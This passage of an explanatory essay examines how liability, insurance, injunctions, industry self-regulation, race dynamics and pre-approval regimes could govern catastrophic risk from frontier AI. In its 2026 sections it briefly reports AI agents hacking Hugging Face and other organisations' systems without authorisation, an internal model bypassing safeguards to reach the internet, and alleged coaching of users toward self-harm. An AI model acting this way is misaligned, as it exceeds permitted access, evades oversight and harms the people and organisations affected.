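The firm goes ahead, even though the decision is harmful on balance and the law makes the firm liable for all the damage. Liability would deter the firm only if it owned at least $5 trillion, because 1 per cent of that is $50 billion.

No AI company has anything like that much. Anthropic's S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, lists $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The share sale could value Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. But most of that value comes from profits that investors expect in future, and much of it would vanish after a catastrophe,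 just when victims needed it.

When a firm can't pay all the damages it owes, a court usually can't collect the rest from shareholders, who lose at most what they invested. A firm can also deliberately limit what victims can collect by putting a dangerous activity into a subsidiary that owns very little. If lawmakers let accident victims collect before the firm's lenders, victims could recover more and banks would have a reason to ask about safety, but the total would still be limited to what the firm owns.

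The judgment-proof problem affects how careful firms are as well as what they choose to do. Suppose the firm in the example could halve the chance of disaster by spending $4 billion on tests. The tests would be worthwhile for society because they would prevent an average of $50 billion of harm. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. But the tests would save this firm an average of only $2.5 billion, so it wouldn't run them.

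Under negligence, a firm pays only if it was less careful than the court thinks it should have been. Running the tests would then reduce the firm's expected payment from $5 billion to nothing, so it would run them. Shavell proves more generally that negligence makes firms take proper care at a lower level of wealth than strict liability does.

But a negligence rule does not stop a careful firm from doing something that is too dangerous even with care. After the tests, the firm expects to gain 50 − 4 = $46 billion, while society expects to lose 50 + 4 − 50 = $4 billion. A negligence rule also lacks much of liability's appeal, because a judge has to know how much testing is enough.

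### What money can't do

Liability is supposed to compensate victims as well as deter firms, but it cannot compensate people who have died. Courts award damages to the relatives of someone who is killed, but a large enough catastrophe could kill the relatives too.

The $10 trillion figure in the example makes this easy to miss. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, so $10 trillion corresponds to about 770,000 deaths. The $13 million comes from studies of what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. It is useful for deciding how much to spend on crash barriers, but almost nobody would agree to die tomorrow for that sum. Even if a firm could pay the full $10 trillion, and so had good reason to be careful, the payment would be a very poor remedy for the deaths.

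### Could the law make firms buy insurance?

A firm that can't pay for a disaster could insure against it, but it has little reason to. If Shavell's person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium goes toward damage that the person would not otherwise have had to pay for. At a fair price, the firm in the example would have to spend $95 billion to insure the $9.5 trillion of harm that it couldn't pay for, and it would rather keep that money.

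The law could require firms to buy insurance, as most countries require drivers to do. The table below shows how insurance would change the firm's decision, assuming that insurers charged a fair price and the firm's own $500 billion was still at risk.

| Cover that the law requires | Premium | Premium plus the firm's own expected loss | Does it go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $5 billion | Yes |
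| $700 billion | $7 billion | $12 billion | Yes |
| $4.5 trillion | $45 billion | $50 billion | Either way |
| $9.5 trillion | $95 billion | $100 billion | No |

The second row shows roughly how much capital all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, held at the end of 2024. That capital has to cover hurricanes, earthquakes and every other risk they insure. Even if they used all of it to insure one AI company, the company would still go ahead. If the law required $4.5 trillion of cover, nobody could sell it, so the requirement would work as a ban. A legislature that wants a ban should vote for one openly instead of imposing it through an insurance requirement.

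Compulsory insurance has limits for smaller losses too. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful when insurers can see how careful they are, and less careful when insurers can't. An insurer can check whether a developer locks its data centre and limits who can copy a model, but would find it much harder to check how the model will behave in situations that nobody has tested. Another option, requiring firms to own a minimum amount of assets, may keep out small firms whose activities would be worth allowing.

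Anthropic has told investors that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have enough capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The lawsuit against the five companies, filed on 12 November 2026, attributes this warning to an amended S-1 of 10 November. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* had already quoted it from the original version, which the company filed on 26 October, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*.

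Companies about to sell shares routinely list everything that could go wrong, partly so that investors can't later say they weren't warned. The sentence is therefore weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but better evidence about insurance, because a company has no obvious reason to exaggerate how exposed it is.

Insurers are cautious about ordinary AI losses as well. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 clauses excluding generative AI from general business liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some AI-specific policies cover only a named model used for its stated purpose. Others exclude any "black-box" system that the customer can't explain, which seems to rule out most of what frontier developers sell. The Decoder's undated *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites the Financial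 Times in putting OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at only about $300 million.

Insurance for AI may improve. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* points out that insurance against cyberattacks developed similarly. Ordinary policies at first covered these attacks without mentioning them, then insurers excluded them, and eventually a separate market grew up. AI insurance could well follow the same path for losses that happen often enough for insurers to learn what they cost. Developers can also pay for some of these losses themselves. The Decoder reports that Anthropic was using its own resources to help fund a $1.5 billion settlement, a small sum next to its cash. But neither a separate insurance market nor developers' own money would cover a loss of $10 trillion.

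### How the nuclear industry shares its liability

Nuclear power is the standard example of an industry whose worst accidents are too large to insure. When private companies first considered building reactors in the United States, insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage, and the companies didn't want to risk everything they owned. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended through 2065.

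The Act now provides money in two layers. The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance for the site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its large reactors, in instalments of about $25 million a year. With around 95 reactors, the two layers add up to roughly $16 billion. If the damage exceeds that, operators owe nothing more, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims.

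Pooling raises far more money than one insurer would offer, and it gives each operator a reason to worry about the safety of the others. But every large reactor owes the same contribution after an accident, however well its owner runs it, so the second layer doesn't reward an operator for taking more care.

Copying the cap for AI would be a mistake. The firm in the example stands to lose $500 billion in a disaster. Capping its liability at $16 billion would cut its expected loss from $5 billion to $0.16 billion, giving it even less reason to be careful. The cap makes more sense for nuclear power because the government wanted companies to build reactors and already licensed them for safety. Licensing is the main way accidents are prevented there, and insurance pays the victims when they happen.

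Removing the cap on liability doesn't solve the problem either. Japanese law puts no limit on what a nuclear operator owes, but it required the owner of the Fukushima plant to arrange only ¥120 billion of cover. Compensation for the 2011 accident has since passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much. The company could pay only because the Japanese government set up a fund to keep it in business.

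### Making firms pay for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should make AI developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's actual loss, to reflect the larger harm the developer risked. Weil would also make developers strictly liable for some AI harms and require them to carry insurance.

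In the example, suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance of a smaller accident that does $1 billion of damage and shows how close the firm came to disaster. Under ordinary liability for the catastrophe, the firm ignores $100 billion − $5 billion = $95 billion of expected harm. To make up for this, the court would have to charge the firm $95 billion ÷ 0.10 = $950 billion after the smaller accident. The firm doesn't have that much, so it is judgment-proof again.

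Even so, the threat would be enough to deter the firm in this case. A 10 per cent chance of losing all $500 billion is an average loss of $50 billion. With the $5 billion the firm already expected to lose, the total is $55 billion, more than the $50 billion it would gain. The firm would be deterred as long as the chance of a smaller accident was above 9 per cent.

American courts may not allow damages on this scale. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the compensation. If a court could add only $9 billion to the $1 billion of compensation, the firm's expected loss would be about $6 billion, and it would go ahead. A 1993 case gives Weil some support. The Supreme Court upheld $10 million of punitive damages although the victim had lost only $19,000, taking into account how much more harm the defendant's scheme might have done. A legislature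 could remove the doubt by authorising larger awards.

A more basic weakness of the proposal is that some catastrophes may come without a smaller accident first. It also rewards a firm for preventing the smaller accidents, which doesn't always prevent the large one. For example, a developer might cut its AI agents off from the internet during tests without finding out why they had been trying to break into other people's computers. And a firm that faces ruin over a near miss has a strong reason to hide it, unless another law requires it to report such incidents.

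### Can a court stop the harm before it happens?

A court can also issue an injunction, which stops a firm before any harm occurs. This remedy doesn't depend on whether the firm could pay for the harm.

In 2008, in a case about the effect of navy sonar on whales, the Supreme Court set out the usual federal test for an injunction before trial. Whoever asks for the injunction must show that they will probably win the case, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without it, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the injunction is in the public interest. Harm is irreparable if money paid later would not put it right. Some courts have treated financial losses as irreparable when the defendant probably could not pay, so the judgment-proof problem can itself help to justify an injunction.

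The federal test requires irreparable harm to be probable, and the Court said that a mere possibility was not enough. In the example, a 1 per cent chance of disaster makes the firm's decision clearly wrong, but a judge who applied the test strictly would refuse to stop the firm. The test works well for a logging company about to cut down a forest, but much less well for a small chance of an enormous harm, which is the main worry about frontier AI. State courts have their own rules, and California's are somewhat more flexible, since a judge there may accept a weaker legal case if the harm from waiting would be greater.

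By mid-November 2026, several plaintiffs had asked American courts for injunctions against AI companies. On 12 November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the groups accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with the community's health, comfort or property.

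The groups allege that the companies can't reliably control their models and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. They cite unauthorised cyberattacks by AI agents and warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could end in catastrophe. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, though Tom's Guide notes that people could keep using the existing ones. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond. No judge had ruled on the request when the news reports appeared.

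Florida's case is against only one company, OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed it in June. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* lists the claims as deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, failure to warn of risks, and public nuisance. On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the judge for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. According to WLRN, he also wants the company to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, stop describing it as safe and reliable, and stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

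Uthmeier used Altman's public support for slowing AI development against OpenAI. He argued that AI leaders had asked the government "to tie them to the mast", according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. Sunstein used the same image for rules that people deliberately make hard to undo. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and would resume only with better safeguards. It had earlier denied that ChatGPT was responsible for the Florida shooting. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times.

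OpenAI's pause could help or hurt its case. A judge may see less need for an emergency order against something the company has stopped doing. But the company paused voluntarily and could resume, and American courts are wary of defendants who stop only when someone sues.

Hindustan Times also reports that eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment.

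A judge would find that order hard to write, because researchers don't agree on how to tell whether a model is aligned. In March 2025, a federal judge refused to stop Anthropic from training its models on music publishers' lyrics while their copyright case continued. TechTarget's *Anthropic's early lawsuit win pushes courts forward on fair use* reports that the judge found the proposed order's details "elusive and poorly defined" and worried that retraining models could impose unforeseeable costs. Copyright raises different questions from safety, but any company under a court order needs to know what it may not do. Florida's request for independent approval is more workable, if someone decides who the approvers are and what they should look for.

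A judge could appoint technical experts to monitor compliance in an AI case, but would then be running a small regulatory agency for that one case. Courts have solved similar problems this way before. The settlement of the American government's antitrust case against Microsoft in the early 2000s created a committee of three technical experts to check that the company complied.

The non-profits face two further obstacles. First, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that the practice cost them money or property. According to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*, a digest of press reports compiled partly by AI, the groups say they had to divert resources from other work. This may be enough, because California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Second, if the groups ask for an order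 before trial, California law will normally require them to guarantee payment for the companies' losses in case the order turns out to be wrong. Delaying products worth billions could cost far more than the four charities own, which is the judgment-proof problem in reverse. State governments are generally exempt, which gives Florida an advantage.

Even a broad order in San Francisco would bind only the five companies in the case, and an order in Florida would bind only one. A competitor could carry on and might gain customers while the others waited. OpenAI made a similar point in its reply to Florida, asking for policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". A legislature can set such policies, which a court can't easily do.

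## Why not rely on the firms to restrain themselves?

An industry can also set its own rules without waiting for a legislature. This should be easier for the five to ten American frontier developers than for an industry with thousands of members.

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups are more likely than large ones to act in their shared interest. Suppose a firm can take a precaution that costs it $1 billion and saves its industry $10 billion by preserving the public's trust. If five equal firms share the benefit, the firm gets back $2 billion, so it takes the precaution even if nobody else helps to pay. If 100 equal firms share it, the firm gets back only $100 million, so it doesn't take the precaution. Members of a small group can also see more easily who isn't contributing.

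Small groups can also bargain more easily. Ronald Coase, in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the people involved would reach the arrangement best for them as a group, whoever had the legal right to begin with. Bargaining always costs something, but five firms need at most ten two-way agreements, while 100 firms could need 4,950. The firms also know the technology better than anyone else does.

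Both arguments are about what is good for the firms. If the $1 billion precaution saved the industry only $500 million but saved everyone else $50 billion, the firms would not take it even if they bargained perfectly, because the people with the most to gain would not be part of the bargain.

### How nuclear operators inspected one another

The strongest precedent for self-restraint comes from nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission told the American nuclear industry to set and police its own safety standards. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a reactor joined. Joseph Rees, an American political scientist, titled his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because executives believed that one more bad accident could turn the public against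 every reactor in the country, which made each company's future depend on whoever ran the worst plant.

Roughly every two years, an INPO team spent about two weeks at each plant. Some of its members were engineers and managers on loan from other companies, who knew what good work looked like and took ideas back to their own employers. The team watched operators at work, checked maintenance and training, and rated the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO kept its reports from the public so that staff would speak frankly. But once a year it showed all the chief executives one another's ratings, which probably embarrassed those with the worst ones.

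Reactors became much more reliable. In 1980 the average American reactor had about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one a year. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, also became stricter after the accident.

INPO owed much of its power to the NRC. INPO spent years criticising Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania whose owner did little in response. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the company's two top executives left. The industry's mutual insurer added to the pressure by covering only INPO members and taking INPO's ratings into account when it set premiums.

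After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care, which had no penalties for members that broke it. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than chemical companies that hadn't joined.

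Frontier AI developers are in a worse position to restrain themselves than the nuclear operators were. No federal agency licenses them, and many insurers are excluding AI from their policies instead of inspecting it. They also compete with each other, so a company that shares what it knows may lose its lead. In 1979 most American electricity companies were local monopolies, so a company lost no customers by teaching another how to run a reactor safely.

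*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a way to supply some of the missing incentives. Government-approved private bodies would certify developers that chose to join, and those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection might persuade firms to join, but it would also remove some of the deterrence that liability provides. The certifiers would compete for business, so the proposal includes safeguards to stop them from attracting developers by being lenient. INPO had no competitors and so had no such incentive to be lenient.

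### How a race makes caution expensive

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (enough to make disaster impossible). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. If the winner's level of precaution is 0.3, the world has a 30 per cent chance of avoiding disaster.

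Suppose there are two teams and each knows how skilled the other is. A lead of 0.2 means that the better team could take a fifth of all possible precautions and still draw level with a rival that took none. Hostility measures how much a team minds losing to a rival that builds AI safely, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it minds a disaster). The better team then chooses

precautions = lead ÷ hostility

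up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the chance of disaster that results.

| | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Hostility of 1** | 90% | 60% |
| **Hostility of 0.5** | 80% | 20% |
| **Hostility of 0.1** | 0% | 0% |

If the lead is 0.1 and hostility is 0.5, for example, the leader takes precautions of 0.2. The other team could win by cutting its own precautions to just under 0.1, but it would have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. Letting the leader win gives it a 20 per cent chance of an outcome it values half as much, so the two options are worth the same to it. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would gain by reducing its precautions enough to overtake it.

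The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that a winner who takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. It also leaves out delays caused by carelessness, such as having to stop work after an accident. But it shows why a firm that wants to be safe may still take too few precautions when its lead is small, and only a few months usually separate the leading American developers.

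Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams tend to take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. This weakens the argument that a few firms can restrain themselves because they can easily watch one another. Watching helps firms enforce an agreement, but if they have no agreement, seeing how close their rivals are can encourage them to take more risks.

### When any one firm can go ahead

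Firms could still cause harm even if they weren't racing and all of them wanted to avoid it. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider steps that affect everyone and that any member of a group can take alone. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is one example. Such a step happens as soon as the most optimistic member thinks it is safe, even if all the others disagree.

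Suppose a step is dangerous, and each of five firms has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent. With 20 firms it is 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 per cent.

Firms that use the same tests, or hire researchers from one another, often make the same mistakes. For the middle column below, we assume that all the firms share a single judgement half the time and judge independently the rest of the time.

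| | Always independent | Shared half the time | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 5 firms goes ahead | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| At least one of 20 firms goes ahead | 88% | 49% | 10% |
| All 5 firms are wrong | 0.001% | 5% | 10% |

Shared judgement makes it less likely that some firm takes the dangerous step, but it also makes agreement among the firms much weaker evidence that a step is safe. Dependence between the firms' mistakes can also raise the risk. If the five firms' mistakes never coincided, perhaps because each had a different blind spot, the chance that one of them went ahead would rise to 50 per cent.

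A firm that is alone in thinking a step is safe should suspect that it is wrong. Suppose half of all proposed steps are dangerous and each firm judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. A firm that thinks a step is safe then has a 90 per cent chance of being right. If one equally reliable firm independently disagrees, the chance falls to 50 per cent, and if four do, it falls to about 0.1 per cent.

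Bostrom and colleagues suggest that groups in this position could share their reasoning or decide by majority vote. If five independent firms voted, the chance of wrongly approving the dangerous step would fall from 41 per cent to 0.9 per cent. But a vote helps only if the losers respect it, and no frontier developer can force another to do so.

### What did AI companies do in 2026?

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

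*Шефът на "Антропик"*, a Bulgarian news report in 24 часа, reports that Amodei wrote in September that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but that similar behaviour by stronger systems could be far worse. Other companies besides OpenAI have had incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta disclosed a testing incident.

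These incidents put pressure on the companies to show restraint. The table below lists separately what they promised, what they did, and what outsiders could confirm.

| | What firms promised | What they did | What outsiders confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside evaluators** | Anthropic and OpenAI promised access like an employee's | Anthropic let in six METR staff in October | METR confirmed that it would report on its access and its limits |
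| **Slower progress** | In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down | In November, Anthropic delayed its next model's main training run | METR found that progress had sped up by October, before the delay |
| **Training pause** | OpenAI said it would resume only with better safeguards | OpenAI said it had paused work on its most capable models | The account is OpenAI's own |

OpenAI's pause in September came after an internal model bypassed safeguards to reach the internet. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control*, the company says it lost ground to competitors because of the pause. The race model predicts that loss, but it leaves out the delay that weak safeguards can cause, which the incident also shows.

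Anthropic's delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because Amodei says no security incident prompted it. The company moved the start of pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest. It announced its 14-day waiting rule at the same time as the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, but smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time.

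Anthropic can reverse these decisions as easily as it made them. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is almost exactly how the leader behaves in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where its precautions depend on the size of its lead. The change is reasonable if pausing alone would hand the lead to a less careful company, but it makes Anthropic's commitment to pause weakest when competitors are close.

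ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accuses all three top developers of having weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years. ARI is an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, so it has reason to stress such cases, but Anthropic's dropped pledge is at least one clear example.

### How much could outsiders see?

The evaluators are the most important change because the public must otherwise rely mostly on what the companies choose to disclose. METR's six staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise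 those redactions in public if it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing a chapter of one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs the company's approval to publish. According to a Reuters report cited by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible. The companies also choose their own reviewers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* noted after Anthropic's announcement that OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan.

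A separate METR project shows what outsiders can achieve. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey whose sample size and framing made it a poor guide to the overall level of risk. From mid-August to late October, METR then studied internal data and interviewed employees.

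In results published on 5 November, scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase. It had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but warned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks.

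METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded Anthropic's public report understated how quickly development was speeding up. Outsiders without access to internal data would have had little basis for disputing Anthropic's report.

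Readers still can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the risks, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is plausible, and it fits Armstrong and colleagues' warning about what rivals know. The redactions would be less of a problem if a government agency could read the full evidence in confidence and act on it.

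### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page agreement. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* gives its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

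Each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unauthorised hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone involved. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

These arrangements resemble INPO's on paper, but they are much weaker. Each company picks its own auditor, and the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, worked for an organisation that the whole industry shared, and they had the backing of an agency that could close reactors.

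Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, points out that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company that broke its public promises. This would make the accord partly enforceable. But it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise of "robust" controls, and a company that withdrew openly might not have deceived anyone.

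Promises that the public can't read are harder still to enforce. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration agreed a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models with leading companies in August but didn't publish it. The White House did publish an earlier set of promises, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which said the companies intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but three years later several of those companies signed another voluntary document.

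### Can one careful company improve the rest?

Amodei argues that competition can make firms safer as well as more reckless. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and others copy it to attract staff and customers. Amodei asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in a practice once a few candidates have cited it.

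This theory reflects well on Amodei's own company, and only he and his rivals know how often it has worked. The case of the evaluators is a partial test. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment soon after Amodei made it, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, and the accord that both companies signed later that month called for outside auditors. Anthropic's example therefore seems to have influenced what other companies promised, but its influence on their actions was less obvious, at least by mid-October.

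Amodei admits that the theory also has a drawback. A company has more influence over others when it is ahead, but getting ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) replies that Anthropic's lead pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers this a poor trade because he thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate. Someone who thinks those practices are nearly good enough could reasonably disagree.

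### Could competitors lawfully agree to slow down?

Firms could escape a race by all agreeing to slow down, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products looks much like one. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to the Chinese edition of the UA.News article. Amodei accepts that, because of antitrust law, some kinds of cooperation would need the government's help.

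Good intentions may not be a defence to an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule by the National Society of Professional Engineers that stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied that it was for Congress to decide whether competition was bad for safety in a particular industry.

Judges have good reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US government accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay equipment to reduce exhaust pollution. The companies settled without admitting it. Frontier AI developers could also profit from a joint slowdown, because each new generation of models costs more to build. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that slowing down would make it easier for investors to see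 how AI companies will become profitable, UA.News reports. A court would find it hard to tell a safety agreement from a cartel.

The law still leaves firms some options. Any company can slow down on its own, as Anthropic has done. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a proposed agreement. Ball suggests that a government agency or an approved private body could pass safety information between developers, since sharing it directly might break the law. That would help firms learn from one another's accidents, but it wouldn't commit any of them to wait.

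Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows them all down, even if they couldn't lawfully agree to slow down among themselves. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, in a case about railway companies that had campaigned for laws against their trucking competitors. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July 2026, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. All three wanted independent outsiders to test the most capable models before release. In November, Amodei said that only a law could ensure that companies complied widely.

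## What do aircraft, medicines and nuclear power show about approval before use?

Companies that make passenger aircraft, medicines or nuclear reactors already have to test each product and convince a government agency that it is acceptably safe before it goes into use. People who want similar rules for AI usually have one of the American agencies in mind.

### How an aircraft gets approved

In the early 1920s anyone in the United States could build an aeroplane and sell seats in it. Crashes were common, and the industry itself asked Congress for regulation because it thought the public wouldn't trust flying otherwise. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 let the Commerce Department license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board, and two years later Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation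 Administration (FAA).

The FAA approves each design by issuing a type certificate, and separately approves the factory's production system. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), the process has seven phases, starting with a briefing on the new design. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the manufacturer to show that the aircraft meets every applicable rule. Its evidence consists of the design, test reports and calculations, according to training material from ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair businesses. The manufacturer also does most of the testing. It must fly the aircraft itself and send the FAA a signed report (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). The FAA can add special conditions for design features that the rules' writers did not foresee (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014).

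For airliners, a system failure that could destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about one in a billion per hour of flight. They worked this out from experience. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and shared the allowance equally among them:

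(1 ÷ 10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000

The figure of 100 was a guess, but the other numbers came from millions of hours of flying.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a type certificate lasts until the manufacturer surrenders it or the FAA suspends, revokes or ends it. The FAA rarely takes any of these steps. It usually orders owners to fix a particular fault, and it can ground every aircraft of one type until they do.

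The FAA says that certifying a new type of aircraft usually takes five to nine years. The cost is hardest on makers of small aeroplanes, because they sell few of each design. In 2013, Congress told the FAA to simplify its rules for small aeroplanes. Congress found that the average small aeroplane in the United States was 40 years old, and partly blamed regulation for the lack of new designs. Safety rules may therefore have kept some pilots in older, more dangerous aircraft.

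### How crashes made flying safer

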